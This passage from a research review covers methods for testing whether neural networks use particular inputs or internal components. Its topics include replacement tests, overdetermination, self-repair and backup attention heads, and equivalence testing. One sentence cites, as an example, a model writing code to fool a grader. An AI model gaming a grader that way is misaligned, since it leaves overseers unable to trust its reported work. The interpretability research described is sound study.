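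For LLaMA, the replacement loss is more than twice the benefit, so in the two-by-two design the use part exceeds the whole gain. Both the loss and the benefit are far below the generating program's 2.067, probably because people's past choices already indicate which options gave high rewards, so a predictor can do without many of the rewards that produced those choices. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from LLaMA's small loss that the participants mostly ignored rewards.

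Better prediction also did not guarantee a more faithful response to changed rewards. A simple learning model scored 0.556 at predicting the choices, worse than LLaMA, but its probabilities changed more like the generating program's when the rewards changed. In a second task, with rewards spread over a map, LLaMA did better on both measures. Xie fine-tuned LLaMA only once per condition, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the gap between every model and the generating program.

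The effect also depended on whether the rewards were deleted or replaced. In a separate set of participants, deleting the rewards raised the Transformer's loss by 0.220, and replacing them raised it by 0.094. LLaMA's loss rose less with deletion than with replacement (0.152 against 0.206). Deletion raised the Transformer's loss by 0.257 even in a condition where rewards had no influence on the choices. These rewards could hardly have helped it predict the choices, but deleting them shifted the remaining tokens to unfamiliar positions, so the increase is consistent with the off-distribution objection.

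### Editing the prompts of deployed models

Retraining a large language model without one kind of information is rarely practical, but anyone with access to the model can edit its prompt and sample new answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this replacement test in a system called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour, then tries 5 to 15 edits and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. In one case, a model made a coding mistake, apparently because a function's parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake, which the investigator can check.

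A well-chosen edit still produces an ordinary prompt, so it avoids much of the off-distribution problem. But it may also change things the investigator didn't mean to change, such as the tone or length of the request. Small effects are also hard to detect. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 30 responses is about 13 percentage points.

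Karvonen and colleagues used the measured results to evaluate three tools for reading a model's internal states. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a causal link between them. This resembles the earlier finding that probes can detect information that a model doesn't use.

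Most of the behaviours were simple, and Karvonen and colleagues think the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. Until there is evidence of that, they recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at judging whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although their training included no such hints.

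## Why an input that is used can seem unused

A model may use an input and still behave the same when that input is changed. Suppose a robot has three sensors that report whether a door is open. The sensors always agree, and the robot's policy follows the majority. If an experimenter falsifies one reading, the other two still form a majority and the robot acts as before. Testing the sensors one at a time would therefore suggest that the robot uses none of them. But if the experimenter falsifies any two readings while the door is closed, the robot tries to walk through it. Retraining the robot without one sensor would not reveal the dependence either, because the other two provide the same information.

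### Causes that can stand in for each other

The robot's behaviour is an example of *overdetermination*, in which an effect has more causes than it needs. This is a problem for counterfactual theories of causation, according to which, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a related problem, *preemption*, in which one cause acts and keeps another from acting. In its example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires, and the second sees this and does not fire. The first assassin's shot kills the dictator, but he would have died without it because the second assassin would have fired.

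David Lewis, who proposed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973, handled preemption by tracing the chain of events. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already held his fire, so the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Lewis thought symmetrical overdetermination, such as two bullets striking at once, was a poor test of a theory because people have no clear judgement about it.

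Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, allow for degrees:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter is decisive, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch first, so N is 5 and the degree is 1/6. The degree for each of the robot's sensors is 1/2. A test that changes one input at a time detects only causes with a degree of 1.

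Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies these ideas to neural networks. Two neurons may each be enough to push a third close to its maximum, so removing either one has little effect. Mueller therefore recommends testing sets of components, and activating inactive components as well as removing active ones. He also notes that researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination. The effects of several components usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference.

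### Self-repair inside a network

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output for a different prompt. A later attention layer often then did more to raise the score of the word the model had originally predicted. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the most likely word also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the word's score. The model was trained without dropout, so its training had not involved missing parts.

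Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one word to the next, sometimes exceeding what was lost. Perhaps 30% of it came from a step that divides the model's internal state by its size. Removing a head tends to make the state smaller, so the division amplifies what is left.

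*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single removal test can understate a component's role. When GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads contribute much of the preference for "Mary". Removing all three lowered the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

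Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measured the effect of removing each head, once with the main heads present and once with them absent, and ranked the heads by how much larger the effect was when the main heads were absent. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

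It is not clear that backups really switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually changed the main component in four models that judged statements true or false. They describe the contribution of a later component as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 when the main component has its normal value, 0 when it carries no signal and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. Those 52 worked against the main signal and did so less as it weakened, with no threshold at which they switched on. The proportion may be different elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Some opposition between components is also normal. In five of seven model families, Patrawala, Feng and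 colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even when nobody has removed anything. On either account, removing only the main component understates its role.

Tucker and colleagues studied redundant information in BERT rather than backup components. They hid random parts of the internal state while training their probes, so that the probes would learn every copy of the sentence structure. Edits based on these probes changed the answers of a question-answering model but had almost no effect on two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suggest that these two models may not use sentence structure. But in every test case, both models answered that the second sentence followed from the first, so their answers may have been too fixed for any edit to change.

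All of this evidence concerns internal parts, not inputs. When an experimenter replaces an input, every layer works from the replacement, and no later layer can recover the original unless another input supplies the same information. If the network completely cancels the effect of the change, its output doesn't depend on that input in that situation. Self-repair alone is therefore no reason to doubt a null result from replacing an input. The evidence for redundant inputs comes from cases like the translation models that did not use pictures until words were missing from the captions.

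Inputs can also act as backups for each other, and then removal and replacement may give opposite results. Suppose a building's controller reads one thermometer and switches to a second if the first stops working. Disconnecting the first thermometer changes nothing, which might suggest that the controller doesn't use it. But replacing its reading with one from another day changes the cooling.

### One decisive step in fifty

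An input that matters only occasionally can seem unused when its effect is averaged. Suppose a robot's task takes 50 steps. At one step, the robot reaches a fork where a signal shows whether to go left or right, and a wrong turn means failure. No other step depends on the signal.

If an experimenter replaces the signal with its value from a random episode, it is wrong half the time. The replacement therefore changes one action in half the episodes:

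½ × 1/50 = 1% of actions

But success falls from 100% to 50%. If the experimenter reverses the signal every time, 2% of actions change and the robot never succeeds.

The measure also affects how likely an experimenter is to notice that the model uses the input. An experimenter who tests 100 randomly chosen steps has a 37% chance of seeing no change, while one who runs ten complete episodes has a 1 in 1,024 chance of seeing no failure.

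A very small average effect can show that large effects are rare. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, shifting the agent's confidence signal changed its action probabilities by an average KL divergence of less than 10⁻⁵. A shift from 50:50 to 90:10 between two actions has a divergence of about 0.5. Since KL divergence can't be negative, changes that large could have occurred in at most one in 50,000 tested steps.

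### Effects that build up over an episode

An agent's action changes what it observes next, so small effects can accumulate. Suppose a touch reading corrects a robot arm's path by 1 millimetre at each step. In a test on recorded observations, removing the reading changes each movement by only 1 millimetre. When the robot acts on its own without the reading, the errors may add up to 5 centimetres over 50 steps, enough to miss a socket, unless it can use its cameras to correct them.

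Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran both kinds of test in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. Pairs of language-model agents played ten-round games, choosing one of two actions each round. In some games, they first exchanged non-binding, one-sentence messages. With messages, the rate at which agents changed their action from one round to the next fell by 73.5 percentage points for Granite 3.3 and by 83.2 points for Qwen 2.5.

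The experimenters then took recorded games with messages, kept the history fixed and calculated each action's probability with and without the partner's latest message. The message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points for Qwen and raised it by 0.75 points for Granite, where the 95% interval reached zero. Judged by this one-step test alone, Granite would seem to hardly use messages. Lorè and colleagues think the large effect over whole games may come from earlier messages, the agent's own messages or the way the interaction develops.

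The 73.5 points don't show that Granite used what its partner wrote, because the experiment included no complete games with placebo messages. Writing messages may have steadied the agents regardless of the content. The one-step result also depends on what the real message is compared with. Unrelated text presented as the partner's message raised Granite's expected switching by 10.9 points, so the real message lowered it by about 10 points relative to this placebo. Either the message's content matters even in a single step, or the unrelated text was disruptive.

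Opposite effects can also cancel out when averaged. Another test compared a message about mutual benefit with one about putting oneself first. Granite's expected switching differed between the two messages by 19.9 points in one direction after the partner chose the first action, and by 12.7 points in the other direction after the partner chose the second. Averaging the two situations equally would leave a difference of only 3.6 points.

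Feedback can hide a model's use of an input as well as amplify its effect. A robot that grips an object badly without touch input may detect the failure with its camera and try again. Its success rate then stays the same, even though removing touch changed its first movement. Comparing its actions with and without touch input, while holding its other observations fixed, would reveal the change.

### Tests that are too weak

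If an input hardly varies, swapping its values between examples hardly changes it. Suppose a warning light is off in 95% of cases. A random swap then gives a different value only 9.5% of the time:

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

Even a policy that always follows the light would change its action in fewer than one case in ten. The experimenter should therefore report how often the replacement changed the input, or calculate the effect only for cases where it did. Swapping near-identical latent tokens has the same weakness.

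A test with too few cases can miss an effect even when the replacement is very different from the original. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts with real touch readings and in 78 of 100 with replaced ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but its standard error is about 5.8 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with a true loss of 10 points.

*Equivalence testing* reverses the usual question. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and then asks whether the data rule out anything larger. In a common version, the experimenter concludes that the effect lies within the margin if the whole 90% confidence interval does. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one against a larger loss and one against a larger gain. With a margin of 5 points and the same success rates, the results would be:

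| Attempts per condition | Difference | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points | −7.5 to 11.5 | Not established |
| 2,000 | 2 points | −0.1 to 4.1 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 2 points | 0.7 to 3.3 | Yes |

With 5,000 attempts, the effect is statistically different from zero and within the margin. The robot uses touch, but touch makes little difference to its success rate. If replacing the readings had no effect, the experimenter would need about 1,100 attempts per condition for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within the margin. Starting both conditions from the same positions can reduce that number.

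The margin of an equivalence test should suit the claim. A margin of 2 points, as in Viveiros and colleagues' tests of latent visual tokens, is reasonable for testing whether a model depends heavily on the tokens, but too wide for testing whether they explain an advantage as small as Monet's. An equivalence test also covers only the measure the experimenter chose. The proportion of changed actions for the robot at the fork would be well within a 5-point margin, even though half its attempts fail.

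### Effects that the network doesn't normally produce

An intervention can also suggest that a model uses something it doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a small network in which an intervention acts through a path that is normally dormant. Suppose an input x determines three neurons and an output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first neuron, h₁, has no connection to the output, and the second, h₂, is always zero, so x affects the output only through h₃. Suppose that x is 1 and the experimenter wants to know whether the network uses the sum h₁ + h₂. The experimenter can raise the sum from 1 to 3, its value in another example where x is 3, by adding 1 to each neuron. Then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1, and the output rises from 1 to 3, just as it would if x had changed to 3. But if the experimenter instead copies the values of both neurons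 from the other example, h₂ remains 0 and the output remains 1.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a similar result by Makelov and colleagues in a language model. Changing one direction in one layer narrowed the gap between the scores of two possible answers by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's whole output widened it by 8%. The paper also cites a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues (not the translation researchers), who argue that such effects can still be meaningful. Such a mismatch doesn't prove that an effect is an illusion, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state.

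This error is mainly a risk for tests on internal states. An input copied whole from another example has a value that occurs in normal operation, though combining it with the other inputs may be off-distribution.

### Checks for real non-use

The first check is to replace inputs together if they could supply the same information. For the robot at the door, this means replacing all three readings with those from a single other moment. If the door is open half the time, the replacements will all be wrong half the time. Two readings taken from different moments would both be wrong only a quarter of the time. To test one sensor, the experimenter can set the other two to contradict each other, so that the tested sensor's reading determines the majority vote.

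If a model fails when inputs are replaced together, that doesn't show which input mattered. A robot without cameras or touch may fail only because it can't see. The comparison that Gong and colleagues made for attention heads avoids this problem. Applied to this robot, it might show that removing touch lowers success from 80% to 78% with clear images and from 50% to 20% with blurred ones. That would mean the robot can use touch when its vision is poor, even though it hardly needs touch otherwise. Xie and Alanwar's robot performed at about chance when its instruction was unreadable and only the coloured square identified the task, so it didn't use the square even as a backup. Replacing the square alone would have given much weaker evidence of this.

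A positive control applies the same test to a model that is known to use the input. One way to get such a model is to train the same design with the redundant source hidden, as Viveiros and colleagues did by masking part of the picture. If the test finds no effect in that model either, it is too weak to support a claim that the input is unused. The control should resemble the kind of use in question. Use at every step is easy to detect, so an experimenter checking for rare use could build a policy that follows the signal at only one step in 50.

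The experimenter should report both the average effect and the largest effects across situations, steps and replacement values. The largest of many noisy estimates will often be large by chance, so the experimenter should confirm it on new episodes. The tests should also include every kind of situation the claim covers. Testing only LIBERO's Object scenes, for example, would have missed nearly all of OpenVLA-OFT's use of language.
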